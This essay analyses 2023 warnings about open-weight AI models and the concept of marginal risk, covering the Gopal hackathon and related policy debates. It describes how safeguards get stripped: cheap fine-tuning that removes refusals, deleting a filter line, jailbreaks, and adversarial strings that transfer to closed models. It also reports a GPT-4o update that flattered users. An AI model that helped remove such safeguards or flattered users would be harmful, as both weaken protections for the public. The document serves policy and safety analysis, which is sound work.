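# From "open models enable harm" to "what do they add?": marginal risk and the 2023 warnings about open-weight AI

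## What open weights are, and two ways to state their risk

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies and research groups publish these models so that others can build on them, but people who want help with fraud, hacking or a biological weapon can download them too. People in AI policy continue to disagree about how much danger publication adds, partly over what the models can do and partly over which question to ask. One question is whether a model can help somebody cause harm. The other is how much more harm people could cause with it than with the means they already have. These questions can have different answers for the same model.

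### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Training adjusts these numbers over a great many examples, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes them as encoding what the model has learned. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that cost. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost for leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

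With a closed model, the developer keeps the model's weights on computers it controls. Users reach the model through a website, an app, or an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive only the model's answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a small dataset, without giving them the weights. Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open once its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the code and training data private or attaches a licence that forbids some uses. "Open source" has a stricter definition, which most models called open source do not meet.

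Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Whether a safeguard remains in place after the weights are published depends on whether it is built into them or runs separately. Refusal training changes the weights. People rate the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they rate well. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Developers of closed models can also monitor accounts and close those that show signs of abuse.

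People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the filter, and the developer has no account to monitor. Refusal training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only aim to make undoing them onerous. A sturdier approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The evidence is promising but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a result in which such filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, while Casper and colleagues cite an attempt at this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss that did not work.

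Users also "jailbreak" closed models, getting around their safeguards by, for instance, rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. But the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open one, can fix the weakness for everyone.

### Five properties of an open release

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart. One is broader access, since a developer can hardly enforce limits on who uses a file once it circulates. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates their misuse risk among well-resourced actors.

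Users can customise an open-weight model more than any interface allows. They can fine-tune it for a minority language or for medical notes, and they can use the same method to remove its refusals.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Local use also prevents the developer from seeing what people do with the model.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

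Monitoring is weak because, by default, the developer does not see any use of the model. Commercial services that host open models do know which models they are running, so some oversight is possible there.

Each of these features of open-weight distribution has benefits. How much harm they lead to is a separate question, and people make several different kinds of claims about it.

### Four kinds of claim

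"The model can give this help" is a capability claim. A tester establishes it by getting the model to give help that an expert judges correct. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this type, in which Google asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If skilled testers make a serious effort, including fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, and get only wrong or useless answers, that is evidence against the claim. A refusal from the model as shipped is weak evidence if the weights are open. Finding the same instructions in a library book is not evidence against the claim at all.

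An uplift claim is a claim that people do a task better with a model than without it, so testing it requires human participants. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others to a control group that attempts the same task without it, usually with internet access. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything. Because running the real task would be unethical, participants work on a safe stand-in, and how closely it resembles the real task is always open to question.

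A trial counts against an uplift claim if both groups do about equally well and the trial was large enough to detect a difference that mattered. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak statistical evidence can mean missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the true difference lies within that bound. A result of "no significant difference" does not show this. The word "uplift" has also caused confusion, since the same guidelines find that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human participants in the comparison.

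"Publishing the weights adds risk that an interface would not" is a release claim. It compares two ways of offering the same model, and the first of the NTIA's three conditions for a marginal risk requires the same kind of comparison. Uplift over web search does not establish the claim, because the closed version might give the same uplift. Evidence that the interface's safeguards prevent very little misuse would count against it. For example, jailbreaks might succeed about as often as fine-tuning does, or customers might be able to remove the refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, and they are right that the quality of the closed safeguards needs to be measured.

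The conclusion that release should be restricted is a policy claim, which needs a judgement about benefits and costs as well as a finding about risk. One can argue against it by showing that restriction would sacrifice large benefits, that it would be futile because similar weights already circulate, or that a defence elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would do more good. Low marginal risk does not by itself justify release. The NTIA warns that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and Kapoor and colleagues say that their six-step framework for assessing risk has no mechanism for weighing benefits against risks. A cautious person could accept that the evidence of uplift is thin and still favour restriction because a release cannot be undone.

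### Marginal risk, with an invented example

Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under a named baseline

The baseline is the situation the release is compared with, such as a world with only web search, with closed models, or with the open models already published. Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference from the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare to supply good data on the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure that first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk their use adds.

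Suppose that of 1,000 people who attempt some harmful task, 10 would succeed with web search, 12 with a closed model and 13 with a new open model. The last row of the table covers the case where an equally capable open model is already in circulation.

| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Successes with the new open model | Addition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 13 | 3 | 1.30 |
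| Closed model | 12 | 13 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Open model already published | 13 | 13 | 0 | 1.00 |

"It helped 13 people" is true if all 13 got usable help from the model. But that is only three more than with search and one more than with the closed model. A statement of marginal risk that doesn't name its baseline could refer to any row of the table.

The ratio in the last column is Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed measure of uplift. It makes tasks easy to compare, but it doesn't show the size of the harm. Three additional successes at petty fraud give the same 1.30 as three at starting an epidemic. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

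Two features of the example could mislead. First, the figure of 12 for the closed model depends on how good its safeguards are. If the developer improved its filters until the closed model gave no useful help, that figure would fall to 10, and the open release would add three successes instead of one even though the open model had not changed. Second, the example holds the number of attempts fixed. If a free and unmonitored model drew in 200 people who would not otherwise have tried, and they succeeded at the same rate of 1.3%, the expected number of successes would be 15.6. That is 5.6 more than with search, although uplift per person would be unchanged. A trial that measures uplift therefore provides one input to marginal risk but omits another, the number of people who try.

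Small improvements are also hard to detect statistically. In a real trial with 1,000 people in each group, results of 10 and 13 successes would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from about six fewer successes per thousand to about twelve more. By the usual approximation, researchers would need roughly 33,000 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 13 per thousand. They would need fewer than 500 to detect a rise from 10 to 50, the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest worth worrying about. A trial of ordinary size can therefore rule out a large improvement without showing whether there is a small one, and a small one matters if the task is harmful enough.

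### Refuting a claim and replacing it

Aristotle defined a refutation as "a proof of the contradictory", in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses. The contradictory of "the model can help" is "the model cannot help". "The model helps no more than a search engine" is a different claim, and it can be true even if the model can help. The encyclopedia illustrates the error of proving something other than the contradictory with a person who claims that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada and an opponent who soundly argues that it is not the biggest. Aristotle also named the specific confusion between a thing said absolutely and a thing said "in a certain respect only". In a passage that Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* quotes, he treats this confusion as a clear case of affirming and denying different points. Capability claims are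 absolute, whereas marginal claims are relative to a baseline.

A critic who answers a capability claim with a marginal one has therefore replaced the original claim with a different one. This can be fair. People who warn about a model usually want something done, and the step from "it can help" to "restrict it" assumes that restriction would keep the help from somebody. That assumption is comparative, even if unstated. If it is false, the argument for restriction loses its support, even though it remains true that the model can help. If the warning was comparative from the start, for example that attackers will do much better with the model than with search, then a sound trial showing equivalence refutes the warning itself.

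When a warning rests on a demonstration without a control group, any claim of uplift is unsupported, though it may still be true. Kapoor and colleagues say that the studies they found incomplete could not by themselves establish a marginal risk, but that the gaps do not show the analysis was flawed. Confirming such a warning requires later evidence that can establish marginal risk.

The other side also replaces one claim with another. Someone who predicted large uplift and then sees a well-run trial rule it out may respond that the model did produce the instructions, which is true but doesn't support the prediction.

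In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a useful way to sort such disagreements. Two people may argue over whether Michael Jordan is tall when one means tall for an academic and the other means tall for a basketball player. Once they agree on the meaning, the argument is over. "Risky" also depends on the comparison. If two people name the same baseline, accept the figures of 10, 12 and 13, and still disagree about publishing the model, they disagree about the policy claim, and another trial of the same kind will not resolve that.

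## 2023: what the warnings about open weights said

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within days someone had posted the complete weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and by March anyone could download them. Meta released the successor, Llama 2, openly in July. From June to October senators, scientists, campaigners and the head of a competing company warned about these two models, or about stronger ones they expected to follow. Some of them warned of risks without comparing them to a baseline, but many of the warnings did include a comparison.

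### The senators' letter of June 2023

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They listed the harms as "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, and other wrongdoing" and did not mention weapons.

The senators' main argument was about the effect of releasing LLaMA openly, and it compared LLaMA with ChatGPT, OpenAI's closed chatbot. They reported that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, and that LLaMA would write it. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They argued that a developer can change a closed model when people abuse it, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They also compared LLaMA with the open models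 that people already had, calling the leak "a significant increase in the sophistication" of what the public could get.

This was thin evidence for a claim about harm. A scammer can write a note begging for money without help, so one refused request does not show that ChatGPT's safeguards would have prevented a fraud. The senators noted that people had misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud. Their examples of what people had done with LLaMA were Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on it and soon withdrew because of its false and troubling answers, and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. Their statement that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model was a prediction.

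They asked Meta nine questions, including what risk assessment it had done before the release, whether it had considered giving researchers an API instead, and whether it had a policy on when to withhold a model. They did not ask for a ban, and they acknowledged that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition.

### Bombs and enriched uranium

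When Meta released Llama 2, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had co-chaired a British government review of AI, compared the release to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, called the comparison "complete hyperbole" in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (19 July 2023).

Hall's remark is an absolute claim about capability, put as an analogy. It includes no testable task and no baseline. Clegg's reply was partly comparative. Clegg said that Meta's open models were "quite stupid" and far from anything that could think for itself, but also that companies were releasing open models "all the time already". If models as good as Llama 2 were already in circulation, withholding it would have prevented little. That argument needs evidence that the other models were as good. Clegg also maintained that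 Llama 2 was safer than any other language model on the internet.

Clegg also used the word "marginal", but just to mean small. According to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), he said that tests of how Llama 2 handled requests for sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material had led to "very marginal" issues. A good result would mean little if the testers had left the model's refusals in place.

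Nuclear analogies came up again on 25 July, when Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. The exchange on open models came near the end (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the senators that open source was good for science and that dangerous code was "a tiny minority" of what people share. He then repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people should be allowed to open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place. Russell said that nobody would think the label freed the company from liability, and that open-source developers should consider whether they were liable for releasing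 things "ripe for misuse".

These analogies assume that open models add a lot of risk, which is the point in dispute. Selling uranium in supermarkets would be reckless because shoppers cannot get it anywhere else, so the marginal risk is enormous. Whether an open model is similar depends on what else its users could use instead. Russell's argument about liability does not need an exact analogy, though, because a seller can be at fault for adding a smaller risk.

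Bengio also made a more testable claim about uplift from future models. As models improved, he said, people without much expertise or computing power would be able to use them for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* quotes him making a similar point about elections. Training a large model might cost $100 million, Bengio said, but someone could take a published one and tune it very cheaply to act as an internet troll. This claim concerns the cost of customising a model and leaves open how much further the resulting propaganda would spread than propaganda written by people.

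### A forecast with a date

The third witness was the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to a closed model called Claude and so, like Meta, had a commercial interest in the subject. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described six months of work with biosecurity specialists on whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei made the baseline explicit by testifying that some steps towards a biological weapon require knowledge that people "cannot" find "on Google or in textbooks" and that takes specialised expertise. The study examined whether AI could supply that knowledge.

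Anthropic said that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a "substantial risk" that AI could supply all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place. When pressed for a recommendation at the hearing, he told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024".

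This was a marginal claim about information, because it concerned what a model adds to search engines and textbooks. It also supported an uplift claim, that many more people would become able to mount a large attack. The public could not check either claim, because Amodei described the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators the rest in private briefings. The testimony includes no figures comparing people's performance with and without a model. The forecast also depended on the trend continuing, which Amodei justified by growth in the number and speed of chips used for training and in the efficiency of the algorithms.

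Amodei discussed open models only briefly in the written testimony, warning that even if careful companies made their own products less dangerous, bad actors might build a model, steal one, or repurpose open-source models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". Under questioning, Amodei said that small and medium-sized open models might do more good than harm, and that even for the largest ones released so far "the risks are relatively limited". Amodei objected to companies continuing to publish larger models that nobody could moderate, alter or withdraw, which the testimony described as "a very dangerous path". Amodei accepted that someone might find a way to publish weights with safeguards that were harder to remove, and wanted the committee to challenge advocates of open release to do it.

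Amodei wanted all new models, not only those with open weights, to pass safety tests before release, and conceded that this might slow AI development substantially.

### "Anyone can find that information"

The year's most direct argument over a baseline was between Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg, at a closed meeting in Washington on 13 September between senators and more than 20 technology executives and advocates. Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology, said a team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find that information on the internet, two people familiar with the meeting told The Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald reprinted. The Center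 for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

Harris had made one claim about capability and another about how cheaply users can remove safeguards. Without disputing either, Zuckerberg challenged the conclusion Harris wanted senators to draw, that Meta had put people in danger by "unilaterally" deciding for the whole world what was safe.

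According to senators who were present, Harris replied that no such guide came up on YouTube, the site Zuckerberg had mentioned, and that one would not have matched the detail and guidance Llama 2 gave anyway. Both men were now comparing Llama 2 with other sources. A controlled trial could have settled part of the dispute, but neither man reported one.

It is also unclear whether the instructions were correct. A model can produce a fluent and alarming recipe that does not work, and a layperson would struggle to tell. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had testified that current systems filled in the difficult steps unreliably, and had called the risks from published open models relatively limited. Harris's demonstration may be consistent with that assessment if Llama 2's answer looked complete but was not.

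Outside the meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that open source was "totally fine" for some things. He said there might be others in the future that developers would not want to publish, so they would need to evaluate models as they went.

### Seger and colleagues: a case about future models

The fullest argument for restricting some releases, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), appeared the same month. Foundation models are large general models that others adapt for particular uses, and the paper considered those that perform a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. It focused mainly on extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure.

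Seger and colleagues argued that such models might bring extreme risks, that publishing the weights would on balance make those risks worse, and that developers could get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways. Of these claims, the second bears on marginal risk. Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway, programmers can usually fix them completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues doubted that this held for AI. Researchers understand little of how a model works internally, so they may be unable to find the source of a failure, and their fixes tend to be partial. People who download a model can also ignore a safer version, and they often have a reason to, because a safety update usually removes something the model could do before.

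In September 2023, Seger and colleagues used a list of factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to assess whether AI leans towards offence or defence. The first factor, "counterfactual possession", is how likely an attacker or defender would be to get the relevant knowledge without the publication. The more likely that is, the less difference publication makes, which is the idea behind marginal risk. The other factors are whether people can absorb and apply the knowledge, how many would work on defences, whether good defences exist, and how hard they are to spread. Seger and colleagues concluded that AI leans towards offence, but called this tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses.

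They measured none of these factors for a particular model. Much of their evidence on misuse consists of demonstrations of what language models can do, such as write convincing phishing emails aimed at named individuals. They did quote one comparative finding, from Anthropic, which reported that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse of biology "relative to solely having internet access". Anthropic thought this effect was "likely small today".

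Seger and colleagues gave more specific evidence on safeguards. Users could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Running the largest Llama 2 model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt, against $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train it, so the expense of training gave little protection once the weights were released. They also described an attack in which researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. This makes closed models harder to use as a baseline, because an open release can weaken them too, and because they were easier to misuse than a baseline with perfect safeguards would imply.

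Seger and colleagues made five recommendations:

- Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first.
- Developers should assess risk rigorously before a release, which includes letting testers fine-tune the model to see what a malicious user could make of it.
- They should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving auditors and researchers special access.
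- Standards bodies, developers and open-source communities should work out which components of a model are safe to publish, and when.
- Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, through liability law, licensing or fines.

In a footnote to the first recommendation, they wrote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and added that they were making no predictions about the next generation. Earlier, though, they had called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose some extreme risks. The two passages are compatible, because one can plan for a possibility without predicting it, but a hurried reader could easily take the paper for a forecast.

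The claim is only that a developer should not publish a model if its risks outweigh the benefits of publishing it. Evidence that Llama 2 added nothing to what a search engine provides would not count against that. The claim is cautious, but it gives no date or capability threshold, which makes it hard to test and harder to disprove than Amodei's forecast.

### Gopal and colleagues: an experiment with two models

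In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues, some of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published an experiment that resembled Harris's demonstration but used human participants. They wanted to know whether the continued release of weights would help malicious people use more capable future models to cause mass death. They organised a hackathon and asked 17 participants to find out how to obtain and release the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Eleven followed the instructions closely and worked for one to three hours.

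Participants entered openly malicious prompts into "Base", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its safeguards, and "Spicy", a version tuned to remove them. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of that tuning at about $200, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Seger and colleagues estimated for training the model. Gopal's team spent another $20 or so training Spicy further on virology, which did not appear to change its overall performance.

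The Base model usually refused, but the Spicy model answered, and the researchers said it gave some participants "nearly all key information needed" to obtain the virus. No participant obtained sufficient information, though one came close. Participants lost considerable time to the model's false statements and invented references. Where participants had missed something important, the researchers questioned the Spicy model themselves to see whether it could provide the missing information. They reported that it could guide a user along the most accessible route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore wrong answers. That is a big condition, because the researchers worried most about non-experts, who would often be unable to meet it.

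The study was small. Even if people like these participants succeeded 16% of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance that a group of 17 would all fail. Both the failure of all 17 and the one near miss are therefore weak evidence about whether Llama 2 was dangerous.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of stronger future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded, will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient" for people to acquire pandemic agents and other biological weapons. Their experiment supports the claim about safeguards, because refusals that held against openly malicious requests disappeared after cheap fine-tuning. The claim about future capabilities is an extrapolation. They wrote that current models had "arguably" not yet reached the point where releasing them did more harm than good, but said that future models would.

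The study did compare two ways of offering the same model. The Base version represented a future closed model whose safeguards work almost perfectly, and the Spicy version represented the same model after somebody has published its weights. The difference between them was meant to show what a release would add.

That baseline is idealised, because someone who announces a plan to start a pandemic is easy to refuse. A real attacker would hide the purpose or use a jailbreak, and the closed models of 2023 often complied. The idealisation is partly justified, since only a closed model's developer can keep repairing its safeguards, but it makes the difference between open and closed models as large as it could be.

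The study had no group that used only a search engine, as critics soon pointed out. This matters more if the closed model refuses every harmful request, because the people it refuses can still search the internet and should do about as well as people who only ever had the internet. Without knowing how many people succeed by searching, one can't convert the difference between the two models' answers into a difference in how many people succeed.

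Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection in part. They wrote that their claim about large language models (LLMs) was "not that LLMs provide information that is otherwise unattainable", but argued that a model makes complicated subjects easier to understand, spares the user from reading many pages, and lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. This amounts to claiming both that models provide uplift and that more people would try, but the hackathon measured neither. Jeff Kaufman, who worked with some of the authors, liked much of the preprint but thought, in *Public Weights?* (2023), that it lacked a settled message.

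Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and mandatory insurance for developers who release a model's weights or fail to protect them from theft. The liability rule would be a narrower version of the one for nuclear power plants, whose owners are responsible for the damage their plants cause, whoever is at fault. A developer would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes above a set number of deaths or amount of economic damage, even if one stranger had removed the safeguards and another had carried out the attack. Gopal and colleagues feared that under the EU's draft AI Act only the person who modified the model would be liable, and that person might never be identified. Developers who didn't carry insurance would face severe criminal penalties. Premiums would rise with a model's biological capability, and a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure.

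The paper also makes a stronger claim, that avoiding the spread of model weights "appears to be necessary – but not sufficient" to prevent a future in which people can abuse highly capable AI to cause mass harm. Read literally, this means that nobody should publish the weights of such models, whereas the insurance scheme would let a developer publish any model it could afford to insure. The two positions are compatible if the paper assumes that premiums for dangerous models would be prohibitive. An insurer would still need to estimate how much a release adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and the hackathon could not provide that estimate.

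### How far "absolute" fits

The table sorts the warnings by the kind of claim and the baseline each speaker used.

| Warning | Main kinds of claim | Baseline | Models at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley, June | Release | ChatGPT; earlier open models | LLaMA |
| Hall, July | Capability, by analogy | None | Llama 2 |
| Bengio and Russell, July | Uplift, release and policy | None stated; the analogies assume scarcity | Mostly future models |
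| Amodei, July | Uplift, release and policy | Google and textbooks; a closed model | Models expected around 2025 or 2026 |
| Harris, September | Capability, then uplift | None, then YouTube | Llama 2 |
| Seger and colleagues, September | Release and policy | Controlled access | Future models |
| Gopal and colleagues, October | Capability, release and policy | A model that refuses | Future models, tested on Llama 2 |

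"Absolute" describes Hall's remark and Harris's opening statement well, but it poorly describes the senators' letter, which compared LLaMA with a named competitor, and Amodei's testimony, which started from what people could find on Google. The warnings in the two research papers were conditional on future capabilities, and both papers compared open release with some form of controlled access. The comparisons were weak because Seger and colleagues relied on reasoning alone, while Gopal and colleagues measured against a closed model better guarded than any that existed.

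Because the warnings differ, they have to be tested against different evidence. A finding that Llama 2 was no more useful than a search engine would weaken Harris's reply to Zuckerberg, but not the forecasts about later models. Those depend on how much help stronger open models give to people who already have the internet. In 2023 nobody who issued these warnings published a figure for how well people did with the internet alone.

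## Late 2023 to January 2024: critics ask for a control group

Within days of Gopal and colleagues publishing the results of their hackathon, critics asked how the same people would have done with a search engine and no model. They asked the same about the research on biological weapons that Seger and colleagues had cited. One of the hackathon paper's authors conceded the point, and in January 2024 RAND and OpenAI published studies that included a control group with only internet access.

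### Why a single group cannot show uplift

Someone who completes a task with a model also benefits from prior knowledge, luck and anything else they can look up. Suppose participants with a model find 60% of the items on a checklist. If similar people with only the internet would find 20%, the model tripled their performance. If they would find 60%, it added nothing, and if 70%, it made them perform worse. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by testing only people who have the model, and recruiting more of them only measures the 60% more precisely.

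*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) had a further complication, because participants could search the web for papers and other material that the models suggested. The researchers had drawn up their checklist from online resources and scientific publications, so experts could find the information without a model, but nobody knew how much of it a non-expert could find in one to three hours.

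An earlier and more influential exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by some of the same researchers, also lacked a control group. Students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate viruses and outlined ways to get them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, a news story in *Science* about the exercise and the reports that followed helped bring the issue to policymakers "at the highest levels". The article also argues that getting the materials is a smaller obstacle than learning to handle living organisms, which takes long trial and error. Adding a control group to a study of access to information would not test that claim.

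### 1a3orn checks the citations

In *Propaganda or Science*, published in early November 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation on biological risk they could find in Seger and colleagues' paper. 1a3orn looked for evidence that models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and for evidence that a lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn pointed out that the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

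1a3orn added that if information is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. This arithmetic is too simple, because an attacker has to complete every step. Suppose one plotter in 1,000 can do the laboratory work, and half of those who can are also able to find the instructions. A model that gave everyone the instructions would double the number of successes, from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 plotters. 1a3orn's argument is sounder when made about the absolute increase, which would still be small.

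The citations were weak. Two were to papers in which researchers had connected GPT-4 to chemistry software, in one case to 17 tools devised by human experts. 1a3orn thought anyone able to build such a system probably would not need the model. Seger and colleagues had also cited OpenAI's documentation as evidence that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The only relevant passage 1a3orn could find was about compounds "publicly available online", which if anything suggests that the internet was already enough.

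1a3orn thought the best evidence was Anthropic's, from more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts. But Anthropic had published its conclusions without the data, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had spent a similar time searching the internet. 1a3orn called this "more than zero evidence" but not a sound basis for policy. That left two academic papers, one on the student exercise and the other an overview with no experiments. The overview's author called it an open question how much better models were than search engines at teaching dangerous topics.

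1a3orn concluded that the citations gave "an illusion of evidence". A co-author of Seger and colleagues' paper replied that 1a3orn had made valid criticisms, both of the literature and of how strongly they had put the case.

Parts of the review were less fair. 1a3orn described the paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, although it mostly recommended assessing risk before release. 1a3orn also called the paper representative on the grounds that AI policy experts had praised it. A reader pointed out in the comments that all four experts were co-authors, and the co-author who had replied added that none of their linked remarks called it good or thoughtful. The review also suggested that Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this research, might have wanted science to fit a conclusion. One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had also supported the institute behind a paper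 1a3orn cited for the opposite view.

The main objection was that Seger and colleagues were writing about future models. Commenters quoted the footnote in which Seger and colleagues declined to say that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the review should have paid more attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper made factual claims about models that might be far off while recommending policies that would begin soon.

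The objection defends the claim but does not make the cited evidence any stronger. Demonstrations with current models can support a forecast only by extrapolation, and extrapolating uplift requires knowing how much current models help beyond what a search engine provides.

### Two claims in one experiment

Jeff Kaufman made a narrower criticism on 1 November, arguing in *Public Weights?* that the paper had mixed two claims. The first was that publishing weights lets other people easily remove the safeguards. The second was that current models, without their safeguards, already help people get the key information needed to cause a pandemic.

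Kaufman thought the hackathon demonstrated the first claim "pretty well". But the researchers didn't need participants for that, since they could have asked the model the questions themselves. Participants were useful for testing the second claim, about uplift, and that test needed a group without access to a model.

Kaufman guessed that such a group would do "quite a bit worse", because models bring together information that is scattered across the internet. People betting on a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%. Kaufman also warned that even a control group would be an imperfect comparison, because people outside a hackathon can take a biology class, read textbooks or pay an expert to answer their questions.

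### A co-author narrows the warning

A co-author of the hackathon paper replied in the comments under 1a3orn's review, though not on behalf of the whole team. The co-author agreed that a Google control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. Without one, the co-author wrote, the assumption that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts "does not follow from the paper". The team was considering whether to run a control group afterward.

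Gopal and colleagues had already started to narrow their paper's claims. Their original abstract warned about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models", and the 1 November version changed this to "future, more capable foundation models". They added that training the model on virology papers had not appreciably improved it. 1a3orn objected that they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without that training.

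The co-author stood by the claim about future models and gave a reason that did not depend on the hackathon. 1a3orn had assumed that a model is a kind of library, which adds little if its books are already public. The co-author thought a model was more like a cheap expert who can explain a difficult concept, suggest how to design an experiment and help interpret the results. As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, the co-author had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette. The useful questions were about which protocol would show whether an experiment had worked. A newcomer would once have asked a senior graduate student and could now probably ask a model.

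The co-author then asked whether people confident that models would not help with biological weapons would also bet that models would have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. If they would not, the co-author wanted them to explain what made weapons different. 1a3orn had suggested that open models might speed up cures for cancer, and the co-author thought it inconsistent to forecast the benefits of future models while judging the dangers by current ones.

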